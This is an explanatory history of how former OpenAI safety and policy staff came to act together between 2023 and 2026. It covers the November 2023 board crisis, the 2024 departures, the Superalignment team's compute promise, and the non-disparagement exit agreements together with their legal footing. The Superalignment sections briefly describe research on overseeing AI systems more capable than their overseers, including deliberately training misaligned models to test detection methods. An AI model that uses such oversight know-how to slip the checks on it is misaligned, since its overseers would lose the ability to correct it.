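# How former OpenAI safety staff became an organized group, 2023 to 2026

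## How OpenAI was governed, and why its staff backed Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. From 2024, some of its former employees, many of them from its safety and policy teams, acted together in public. They shared a lawyer, signed open letters, filed a brief in a lawsuit and petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Most former employees take no public part in arguments over OpenAI's safety or governance.

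In November 2023, the board that was supposed to guard OpenAI's mission dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days, about 97 percent of employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and Altman return. The signers included at least one later critic of the company, the safety researcher Rosie Campbell.

### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a charity in 2015. They worried that Google, which answers to shareholders, would otherwise be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's articles of incorporation state that its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and they rule out private gain. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing a later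 attempt to change OpenAI's structure, collects the relevant documents. The letter is advocacy, but its account of the structure relies mostly on OpenAI's own announcements and Altman's testimony to Congress.

Donors gave the charity $130.5 million, but by 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions for computing power and salaries. They set up a company, governed by the charity's board, that could take investors' money. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the charity. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* includes a statement by Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, that put the cap at 100 times the amount invested. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission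 might conflict.

Nonprofit control gave the directors an unusual duty to the mission, with no obligation to keep the company valuable. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." Under its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first and would help it instead. Altman defended this structure before Congress in May 2023, six months before the board fired him.

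A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so state attorneys general enforce the directors' duty on the public's behalf. For OpenAI, this authority belonged to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity had incorporated, and California, where it held its assets. Because the nonprofit controlled the company, its directors' duty extended to how the company built its technology.

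Employees also had a financial stake in OpenAI because, besides salaries, it paid them in units that entitled the holder to a share of its future profits. The units vested over time, so employees had to stay to earn them. The units were not traded on a stock exchange, so employees turned them into cash mainly through sales to outside investors, which OpenAI usually arranged once a year. In November 2023, the investment firm Thrive Capital was due to lead one of these sales at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

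The best-known group of safety staff was the Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led with the researcher Jan Leike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an early member, described its task in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. OpenAI controlled its existing models by having people rate their answers and training the models toward the answers the raters preferred. Raters cannot do this for work they don't understand, such as a million lines of complicated code, so the team was looking for a method that would still work on systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Campbell worked on policy and on what OpenAI called AGI readiness. According to Piedmont Exedra, which covered her testimony at a 2026 trial, her team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried especially about a few companies controlling most of the world's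 AI capability.

### November 17 to 22, 2023

The board's six members that autumn were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center on security and technology. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director without warning.

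On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman with immediate effect. The only reason they gave in their public statement was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit within hours (Giles, 2023, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*). Three senior researchers resigned as well.

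On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees in a memo that Altman's firing resulted from a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance, according to Fortune (2023). Investors were already pressing for Altman's return.

Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, in place of Murati, who had wanted to bring Altman back. Dozens of employees said they were resigning.

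By Monday morning Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced a new research team led by Altman, and the staff letter was circulating. The signers called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI. They asked the whole board to resign and wanted two new lead independent directors appointed and Altman and Brockman reinstated. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join the new Microsoft team, where they had all been promised places. Murati and others posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X that morning.

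About 500 people had signed the letter at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 of 770 employees by the end of the day. Other reports that week gave slightly lower totals, probably because they used earlier counts. The Associated Press had a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an OpenAI employee, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted. Since then, nobody seems to have disputed the rough proportion of staff who signed.

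Sutskever, the chief scientist, was also on the list. He had voted on Friday to dismiss Altman, but by Monday he was threatening to quit unless the whole board, including himself, resigned. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal.

On Tuesday the three outside directors were still holding out and seemed willing to test how many of the signers would actually leave, but they gave way that night. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board made up of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs. "Looks like the money won," Fortune (2023) wrote in a November 22 column, predicting that the episode would move OpenAI further from its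 safety-first origins. Altman had agreed to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that his behavior "did not mandate removal." He then rejoined the board.

### Why almost everyone signed

The signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign," which left each of them free to stay. The count of 747 therefore shows how many people were willing to put pressure on the board, but it is weak evidence of how many would have left. The threat was still believable because other employers were ready to hire them. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Salesforce's, Marc Benioff, openly courting the staff on the Monday. Nadella testified in 2026 that Altman's group had begun talking about starting its own company and that he wanted to "hang onto the band," according to courtroom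 notes by Field and Lopatto (2026).

The signers themselves gave loyalty to Altman as their reason at the time. "Everyone at @OpenAI is united," the researcher Noam Brown wrote on the Monday. Brockman, one of the two men the petition supported, later recalled people canceling Thanksgiving plans, crowding into backyards around the Bay Area to give speeches, and opening the petition in such numbers that Google Docs crashed (*OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*). Fortune (2023) treated the line about OpenAI being nothing without its people as a sentiment that employees widely shared.

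The staff had also changed after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. OpenAI hired hundreds of people, often from product, sales and marketing, whom Fortune (2024) contrasted with earlier employees from AI research and safety. People who had joined a fast-growing software business had little reason to side with directors whose duty was to a charity's mission. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) interpreted the episode as a choice between the cautious laboratory and something closer to a normal startup, and said most employees preferred the startup.

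But loyalty cannot explain some of the most prominent signatures. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter, though their complaints had helped bring about Altman's dismissal. Sutskever had written the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, as he confirmed on the witness stand in May 2026. Murati had raised problems with the board too. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported her testimony, in which she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." A signature is therefore poor evidence that the signer trusted Altman.

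There is better evidence that staff backed Altman because the board failed to explain itself. The directors' statement on Friday contained no example of what Altman had concealed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, the company's executives at one point gave the directors thirty minutes to explain the decision or resign, and said they would otherwise quit. The signers complained in their letter that the directors had told the leadership that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission." This was a defensible reading of the Charter, but it must have alarmed people who had heard no other reason for the dismissal.

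Shear, the new chief executive chosen by the board, wrote publicly that "the board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," in a post that Fortune (2023) quoted on the Monday. Together with the silence, his statement gave employees who might have backed the directors for the sake of safety less reason to do so.

The directors' reasons for firing Altman came out much later. Toner discussed them in a May 2024 interview and testified in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause," she told the court, according to Fortune (2026). The pattern had to do with Altman's honesty and with resistance to the board's oversight. That case is hard to make in one sentence, which may be part of why the directors never made it to the staff. Their process didn't help either. Field and Lopatto noted from Toner's testimony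 that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, pulled either man's personnel file, or consulted Microsoft.

McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Her account is secondhand, and she lost her board seat because of the staff revolt, but it fits the rest of that weekend, when the board said very little while Altman's side talked to the staff.

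Staff also had a financial reason to back Altman. The Information reported that his removal had put the Thrive sale at risk and, once he was back, that it would go ahead after all. Employees with vested units stood to lose a chance to cash out within weeks, and possibly the units' whole value if most of the staff left. Platformer put the stakes for employees in the millions of dollars. Aschenbrenner, who left in 2024 just before his first units would have vested, said that OpenAI still offered him equity worth close to a million dollars. Longer-serving colleagues would presumably have had more.

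The argument that money motivated the staff rests on incentives and timing. It is a strong inference, since the staff of almost any company would want a sale like that to go through, but it doesn't establish how much the money mattered to any particular person. Someone with units to sell may also have signed out of sincere fear for OpenAI's research.

The best witness to peer pressure is Aschenbrenner, who resisted it. He told Patel that he did not sign the employee letter "despite pressure to do so." He also said that a company lawyer who questioned him before his dismissal in 2024 asked what he had been up to during the board events and whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about his account for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Aschenbrenner had a grievance, and OpenAI told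 employees that it had fired him for leaking. Toner has also said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, though she was a party to the dispute.

Even without testimony, the number of signatures on the letter makes it plausible that staff felt pressure to sign. When 500 of 770 people had signed, a missing name meant little. By Monday night only 23 were missing, and everyone could see that Altman might well return as the boss of anyone who had held out. Pressure explains the last couple of hundred signatures better than the first 500, which people gave when the outcome was still open.

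### Which safety staff signed

Campbell has given the fullest account by a safety employee who signed. She told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report, quoted her testimony that Altman's return seemed "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate." She signed the same text as everyone else, although the move to Microsoft, which most signers treated as leverage, was the outcome she wanted to prevent.

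Sutskever gave a similar explanation to hers, testifying that he had changed sides and signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Going by these two accounts, someone could think the board was right about Altman, or at least right to worry about safety, and still conclude by Monday that the only options left were OpenAI under Altman or no OpenAI.

Campbell's testimony calls for some caution, partly because she gave it two and a half years after the event. She appeared as a witness for Musk, whose lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. By then she had also joined the group of former employees who filed a brief in the same lawsuit (Fortune, 2025), so an explanation that reconciled her signature with her later views was convenient. But she also said things in court that didn't help Musk, including that his own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to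 safety than OpenAI. The verdict doesn't help settle how reliable her account is, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and never reached the substance of the case, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026).

She testified that after Altman's return, she was worried about the new directors because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

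Among those who did not sign, Aschenbrenner is the one who has explained why. By Monday morning he thought the directors should probably resign, because they had lost too much credibility with the employees, but he objected that the letter "didn't call for an independent board." That is not quite right, since the signers did ask for two new lead independent directors. They also suggested names and wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated at the same time, so he may have meant that the resulting board would not be independent of Altman.

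He also named the two most senior people who had not signed: Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, and Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who did not work on safety. He did not say why either had not signed. If he is right, Sutskever signed after voting to dismiss Altman, but Leike, the other leader of OpenAI's main safety team, did not sign.

It is unclear how the rest of the safety staff divided. Patel suggested in the interview that only about eight people had held out, and Aschenbrenner replied "Not that many people," which doesn't clearly confirm or correct the number. By the Monday count, 23 people had held out. No breakdown by team has come out, and the overall percentage doesn't show how the safety staff divided, because 23 people could be a large part of a small team.

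An anonymous letter to the board that month, purportedly from former OpenAI employees, complained about Altman's conduct. It is very weak evidence that former employees were already organizing in 2023, because readers cannot tell how many people wrote it, whether they had really worked at OpenAI, or whether any of them took part in what came later. Sutskever and Murati have since testified under oath that Altman was dishonest, which makes such complaints easier to believe but does not show who wrote the letter.

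Very few of the safety staff said publicly in the following months what they had thought of the dismissal. Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that hardly anyone apart from Leike, who resigned that month, had spoken up, and pointed to the exit agreements, under which departing employees who criticized the company could lose their equity. Transformer reported that by early June, many of the few employees who had refused to sign the staff letter backing Altman had also resigned.

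## The safety staff who left in 2024 and the reasons they gave

A press copy of the staff letter supports part of what Aschenbrenner said about who had resisted signing it. The copy, from The New York Times, had 702 names, according to Quartz. Gizmodo found that Leike, Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, all of the Superalignment team, were not on it. Neither were Karpathy and two AI governance employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe. Any of the six could have been among the few dozen who signed later. All six had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024.

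But people who signed also left. Miles Brundage, who resigned in October 2024, had been one of the first to call for Altman's return, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

| Who | Work at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | How | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment | February 15 | Resigned | None at first |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | April 11 | Dismissed | OpenAI alleged a leak; he disputes its account |
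| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | By April 18 | Resigned | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly near AGI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-lead of Superalignment | Announced May 14 | Resigned | A new project |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy | May 14 | Resigned | Criticized OpenAI's failures to take responsibility |
| Jan Leike | Co-lead of Superalignment | Announced May 14 | Resigned | Disagreed with leadership about priorities |
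| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser, AGI Readiness | October 25 | Resigned | Independence and freedom to publish |
| Richard Ngo | Governance | Announced November 13 | Resigned | Harder to trust that his work would do good |
| Steven Adler | Safety research | Mid-November | Resigned | Alarm at the pace of AI development |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy, AGI Readiness | End of November | Resigned | Brundage's exit and the closure of the team |

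Carroll Wainwright, another safety employee, also left in 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* lists him among departed staff but gives no date or reason for his departure.

### February to May

Saunders announced his resignation on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He described some of his work, but when someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment," according to *OpenAI*, a May 2024 roundup by the blogger thezvi.

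In April OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak of confidential information. Aschenbrenner says the company fired him for raising security concerns with the board. Based on public information, thezvi thought the breach looked technical and harmless, but acknowledged that OpenAI might have had no choice. Either way, Aschenbrenner was fired, so his case is little help in explaining why others resigned.

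Kokotajlo left in protest. He had joined in 2022 and had been thinking of quitting before the board dismissed Altman. He said it "sort of sealed the deal" when the directors who cared most about AGI safety lost their seats. He gave his fullest explanation to Goldman in *Exodus at OpenAI* (August 2024). He believed that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and was not ready for what would follow. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining more say over what could be published.

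Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday, May 14, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Leike followed almost immediately with a post that read "I resigned," which Fortune (2024) reported the next day. Krueger also resigned that Tuesday. Her public complaints later that month went well beyond the treatment of Superalignment.

The two leaders of Superalignment explained their departures very differently. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. He later founded the company Safe Superintelligence. On Friday, the day after his last day at OpenAI, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He wanted more effort on security, monitoring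 and preparing for the next generations of models, and he said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Sutskever's warm farewell is weak evidence of what he thought, since he had not returned to work after voting to dismiss Altman. The exit agreements also discouraged criticism, so politeness or silence from departing staff in the spring of 2024 doesn't show that they were content.

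### The promise of 20 percent

Leike's complaint about computing power concerned a public promise. OpenAI had launched Superalignment in July 2023 with a four-year goal. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align much more capable systems.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* listed three kinds of work needed to build the first automated researcher. The first was finding a way to train models on tasks too hard for people to judge, partly by having other AI systems help judge them. The second was automating the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. The third was testing all of these methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods caught them.

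For this work, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." This was a fixed amount, based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and it would become a small share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and it expected many teams to contribute.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team got far less than that share. OpenAI gave it an ordinary allocation, which was reset every quarter. Researchers could ask for more capacity between resets, but the company's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still did some research, including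 a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

According to one of the sources, nobody told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or even 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024. But OpenAI shut the team down in the first year, which makes it harder to believe that it meant to catch up later.

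Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, when the team lost Sutskever, the one member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short from the start, and they could both be right. All of them spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their equity, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Their accounts are good evidence that the team was very short of computing power, especially as Leike said much the same under his own name, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its promise, because the promise was so vague.

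Altman and Brockman replied on X to Leike, whose team had been set up to work on systems that did not exist yet. They thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, but emphasized rigorous testing and learning from systems as OpenAI built them.

On May 17, the day Leike explained his resignation, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into wider research (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams, where some continued similar projects. John Schulman, another co-founder, seems to have taken over the work, according to the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. He left in August for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, which Leike had also joined.

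In July, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI still planned to honor the promise (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They described it as a commitment of 20 percent of the company's computing resources to AI safety research, which is broader than what OpenAI had offered.

### How many left

In the best-known estimate of the losses, Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within the year. He counted people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful systems and left out staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products.

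The known departures roughly match Kokotajlo's figures. Goldman listed ten people who had left, among them Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Adding Kokotajlo, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov makes 14, which equals the drop from 30 to 16. The match is partly luck, since others such as O'Keefe had also left, and Kokotajlo did not publish a list or explain how he treated new hires. His figures are an informed estimate by an insider who had already fallen out with the company.

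The claim also grew as people repeated it. In October, Fortune (2024) wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, using a wider category than Kokotajlo's. Obsolete changed "nearly half" to "more than half."

OpenAI did not dispute the count in its answer to Goldman. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the AI safety community exaggerated the danger to humanity, so they would not have seen the departures as much of a loss.

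### The end of AGI Readiness

Brundage had been at OpenAI for more than six years. He led its policy research and then the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable AI. In October he announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was breaking up the team. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest of the staff moved to other teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team led by Joshua Achiam that Altman had announced in September. OpenAI later broke up that team too and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

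Brundage explained his departure in friendly terms in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He encouraged most people who could work at OpenAI to do so, and told colleagues that the company had offered to support his future research. He wanted to influence AI from outside the industry, where people would have less reason to suspect him of bias, and to publish more freely. He wrote that some limits were reasonable and that he had helped write OpenAI's own rules, "but for me the constraints have become too much." Kokotajlo had made a harsher version of this complaint two months earlier. The complaint is more credible because both a critic and a colleague on good terms with the company raised it.

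Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI. Obsolete suspected that he was more frustrated than he let on, and pointed to reports that OpenAI was about to restructure. In 2019 Brundage had said that OpenAI's nonprofit status had partly attracted him to the company, and that its new for-profit arm had worried him until he looked into the details. The suspicion is reasonable, but Brundage did not give the restructuring as a reason for leaving.

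Ngo, who reported to Brundage, resigned three weeks after him. He told colleagues that he still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which began with Altman's dismissal and return. He said this had made it harder to trust that his work "would benefit the world long-term." He also said that he had enjoyed his time at OpenAI and that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, as DatacenterDynamics reported. A week before Ngo resigned, Lilian Weng, the vice president for research and safety, had announced her resignation.

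Campbell linked her departure to the team's closure more directly than the others did. She had joined in 2021 to work on safety policies for developers using OpenAI's models, and later worked closely with Brundage. In a message that Futurism covered, she wrote that with him and the team gone, she could pursue the mission "more effectively externally." She told colleagues that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her, and that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. Adler said nothing publicly about his departure until January 2025.

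### Protest, other work and silence

Kokotajlo and Leike are the clearest cases of people who resigned because they had lost faith in how OpenAI was run, and Krueger's later criticism puts her close to them. Ngo and Campbell had serious doubts but described them gently, alongside other reasons. Brundage presented his departure mainly as a way to do his work better.

Others said only what they would do next, or said very little. O'Keefe became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI. Ryan Lowe, a safety researcher who left in the spring, said he had "a few projects in the oven" and praised Leike.

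Wu left in July and at first said nothing publicly. In September, after reports of the planned restructuring, he told Vox that the original nonprofit seemed to have been "disempowered."

### Who already knew whom

Most of these people had worked together before any of them acted together in public. Saunders and Aschenbrenner were on the team that Sutskever and Leike led. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe belonged to the same governance team, according to Lawfare. Brundage was Ngo's manager and Campbell's close colleague.

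Some of the ties were older and connected people on different teams. Brundage, Sutskever and Wu co-wrote a 2019 paper on the policy implications of GPT-2, an early language model. Their co-authors included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later left to start Anthropic. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors who were at OpenAI at the time still worked there, though five years is a long time at a young technology company.

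These connections made later cooperation easy, but they are not evidence that people planned their exits together. Kokotajlo said they had not: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." Brundage's resignation did lead to Campbell's, but because Campbell had lost a colleague and a team. There is no sign that the two had an agreement. When Kokotajlo said this in August 2024, he and Saunders, who had worked on different teams, were already writing to a California state senator together.

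## The exit agreements and the campaign against them, May to July 2024

When Saunders resigned in February 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and never to reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. On May 17, the day Leike explained his resignation, Kelsey Piper (2024) described the agreement in a Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Within a week, OpenAI apologized and withdrew the threat to cancel equity.

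### How the contract worked

OpenAI's hold over departing staff began with papers they had signed when they joined. One line required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or lose their units, including vested ones. In *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a forum thread from that month, one writer who had spoken to OpenAI staff reported finding nobody who had given the line much thought. They had little reason to, since lawyers normally use the term for a waiver of legal claims, which departing employees routinely sign.

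The release OpenAI presented at the end went much further. Besides waiving claims, employees agreed to settle disputes by arbitration, not to poach OpenAI's staff, not to interfere with its business relationships and not to disparage it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from about the end of May, quotes the main clauses. The non-disparagement clause barred signers from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation." As quoted, it has no end date and no exception for true statements. Signers also had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever," so they could not explain why they were staying quiet. Signers who broke either promise faced "liability for all damages OpenAI might incur," with no upper limit.

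People disagreed about how much this prohibited. Piper understood it as a lifelong ban on criticizing OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who had signed it and went on to head research at the evaluation group METR, had assumed she could still make reasonable or factual criticisms, because a ban on even those seemed absurd. The phrase about harming OpenAI's reputation gives her reading some support. But serious criticism of a company usually harms its reputation, and the critic usually knows that, so a cautious person would have kept quiet.

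The LessWrong post also interpreted the ban on interference as covering anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that it only stopped people from stealing the company's business relationships. Hilton's interpretation is closer to the text of the ban, which lists employees, founders, suppliers, vendors and investors, and the authors acknowledged that he might be right.

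Contracts normally require each side to give something of value. In this one, OpenAI agreed to let employees keep vested equity that was already theirs, according to a second Vox report by Piper, which published the documents on May 22. Aschenbrenner refused to sign, although his units had not yet vested and he would at least have gained something by signing, as the blogger Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI #8*.

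OpenAI told employees in its separation letter that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the release itself expired after seven days, which left very little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a long contract. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days." Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity."

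A lawyer might have noticed that the original papers required only a general release. A commenter in the forum thread, who was not a lawyer, suggested that employees could meet the sixty-day condition by sending OpenAI a plain release of their own. This seems plausible from the wording, though OpenAI would presumably have objected.

After one former employee declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead wrote that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events." Tender offers, the sales to outside investors, were the only practical way to cash out. There had been three by then, starting in 2021, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars in shares* (2024). Without them, a holder would have had to wait for OpenAI to distribute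 profits, which Zvi expected to take years if it happened at all. The second threat was therefore nearly as serious as the first, and OpenAI could carry it out while truthfully saying that it had never taken anyone's equity.

The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled employee equity let OpenAI reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, and choose who took part in tender offers, as it saw fit. OpenAI could also buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value." Former employees told CNBC that with each grant they had sent the tax authorities a form putting that value at $0. Some asked OpenAI whether it could take their units for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at that price.

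Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the threat to equity dated from 2019. The non-disparagement clause is older. Jeremy Schlatter worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was only a charity and had no equity to offer, and he had signed an agreement with such a clause but without the financial threat.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo had about $1.7 million in vested units when he resigned in April 2024. The blog post *OpenAI Exodus* put this at 85 percent of his family's net worth. In a statement on June 4, he said the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made it clear that he would lose the units in sixty days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticize the company later mattered more to them than the units. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and, he said, "they accepted my decision, and we parted ways."

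Because he had not signed the exit agreement, he had not promised secrecy. He could confirm under his own name what Piper's other sources could only tell her anonymously, which made her story much stronger.

Piper's first report said that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity, while OpenAI said that it had never canceled anyone's. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kokotajlo had accepted the loss, but he resigned in April, so his sixty days would have ended at the end of May at the earliest. By May 23, probably before his deadline, OpenAI had promised not to cancel any vested units. Lessig later wrote that OpenAI had restored Kokotajlo's equity, and on OpenAI's account he had never lost it, but either way he kept the units. His case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have carried out its threat, because the company withdrew it first.

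The LessWrong post listed O'Keefe, Krueger and Evan Hubinger as also free of the agreement, without establishing whether they had refused to sign it or had never been offered it. According to Vox, most former employees gave in to the pressure.

### Were the units wages?

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo and other former employees without charge, argued that California law already protected them. In a June interview with Gazetteer SF, he said that vested equity counts as wages, and that an employer cannot make departing employees promise anything new before paying them wages they have already earned.

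In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court of California said that employers must pay earned wages immediately when they dismiss someone and within 72 hours when someone quits without notice, and that the two sides cannot agree to waive this. If the first step is right, it follows fairly easily that the sixty-day condition would be void even for an employee who had read and knowingly accepted it.

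It is unclear whether OpenAI's units were wages and whether employees had fully earned them. Schachter was a stockbroker who chose to take part of his pay as discounted stock, knowing that he would forfeit it if he quit within two years. He quit early and sued for the money. The court agreed that the restricted stock was a wage, which helps Lessig's argument. But it ruled against Schachter because employees earn incentive pay only when they have met the conditions of the plan, and he had not.

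Kokotajlo had worked long enough for his units to vest. OpenAI could still have argued that signing a release was one more condition that employees had accepted when they joined. The best answer is probably that employees had agreed to sign a general release, and OpenAI gave them a different agreement.

A newer case, *Shah v. Skillz*, is less helpful to Lessig. In April 2024, a California appeal court held in that case that stock options are not wages. CalChamber's *Stock Options Are Not "Wages" in California* (2024) explains the court's reasoning that an option is a right to buy shares, not an amount of money, and that nobody can fix its value in advance because share prices move unpredictably. The judges distinguished *Schachter* because it involved restricted stock, according to the National Law Review's *Court of Appeal Holds Stock Options Are Not Wages*. The law firm Fox Rothschild's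 *Stock Options Are Not Wages Under the California Labor Code* (2024) adds that employers still cannot make departing staff forfeit vested restricted stock.

OpenAI's units differed from both options and ordinary restricted stock. Employees already held them, as with restricted stock, but their value was hard to determine, like that of the options in *Shah*, because it depended on future profits and was listed as zero on the employees' own tax forms. Gazetteer SF reported Lessig's claim as being about "vested options," a version that is hard to reconcile with *Shah*. The narrower claim that vested units resemble vested restricted stock is reasonable but unsettled. In June, after OpenAI had given up the threat, Lessig was still only considering a lawsuit, so no court had yet needed to decide the question.

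*Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, another forum post, argued from general contract law that the non-disparagement promise was probably unenforceable, because employers cannot impose new terms on people without giving them something in return. The post was written by someone who had not seen the contracts, and it warned that California statutes might change the answer. But the documents that Piper published support the argument, because they confirm that OpenAI offered employees nothing they did not already have. Barnes later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

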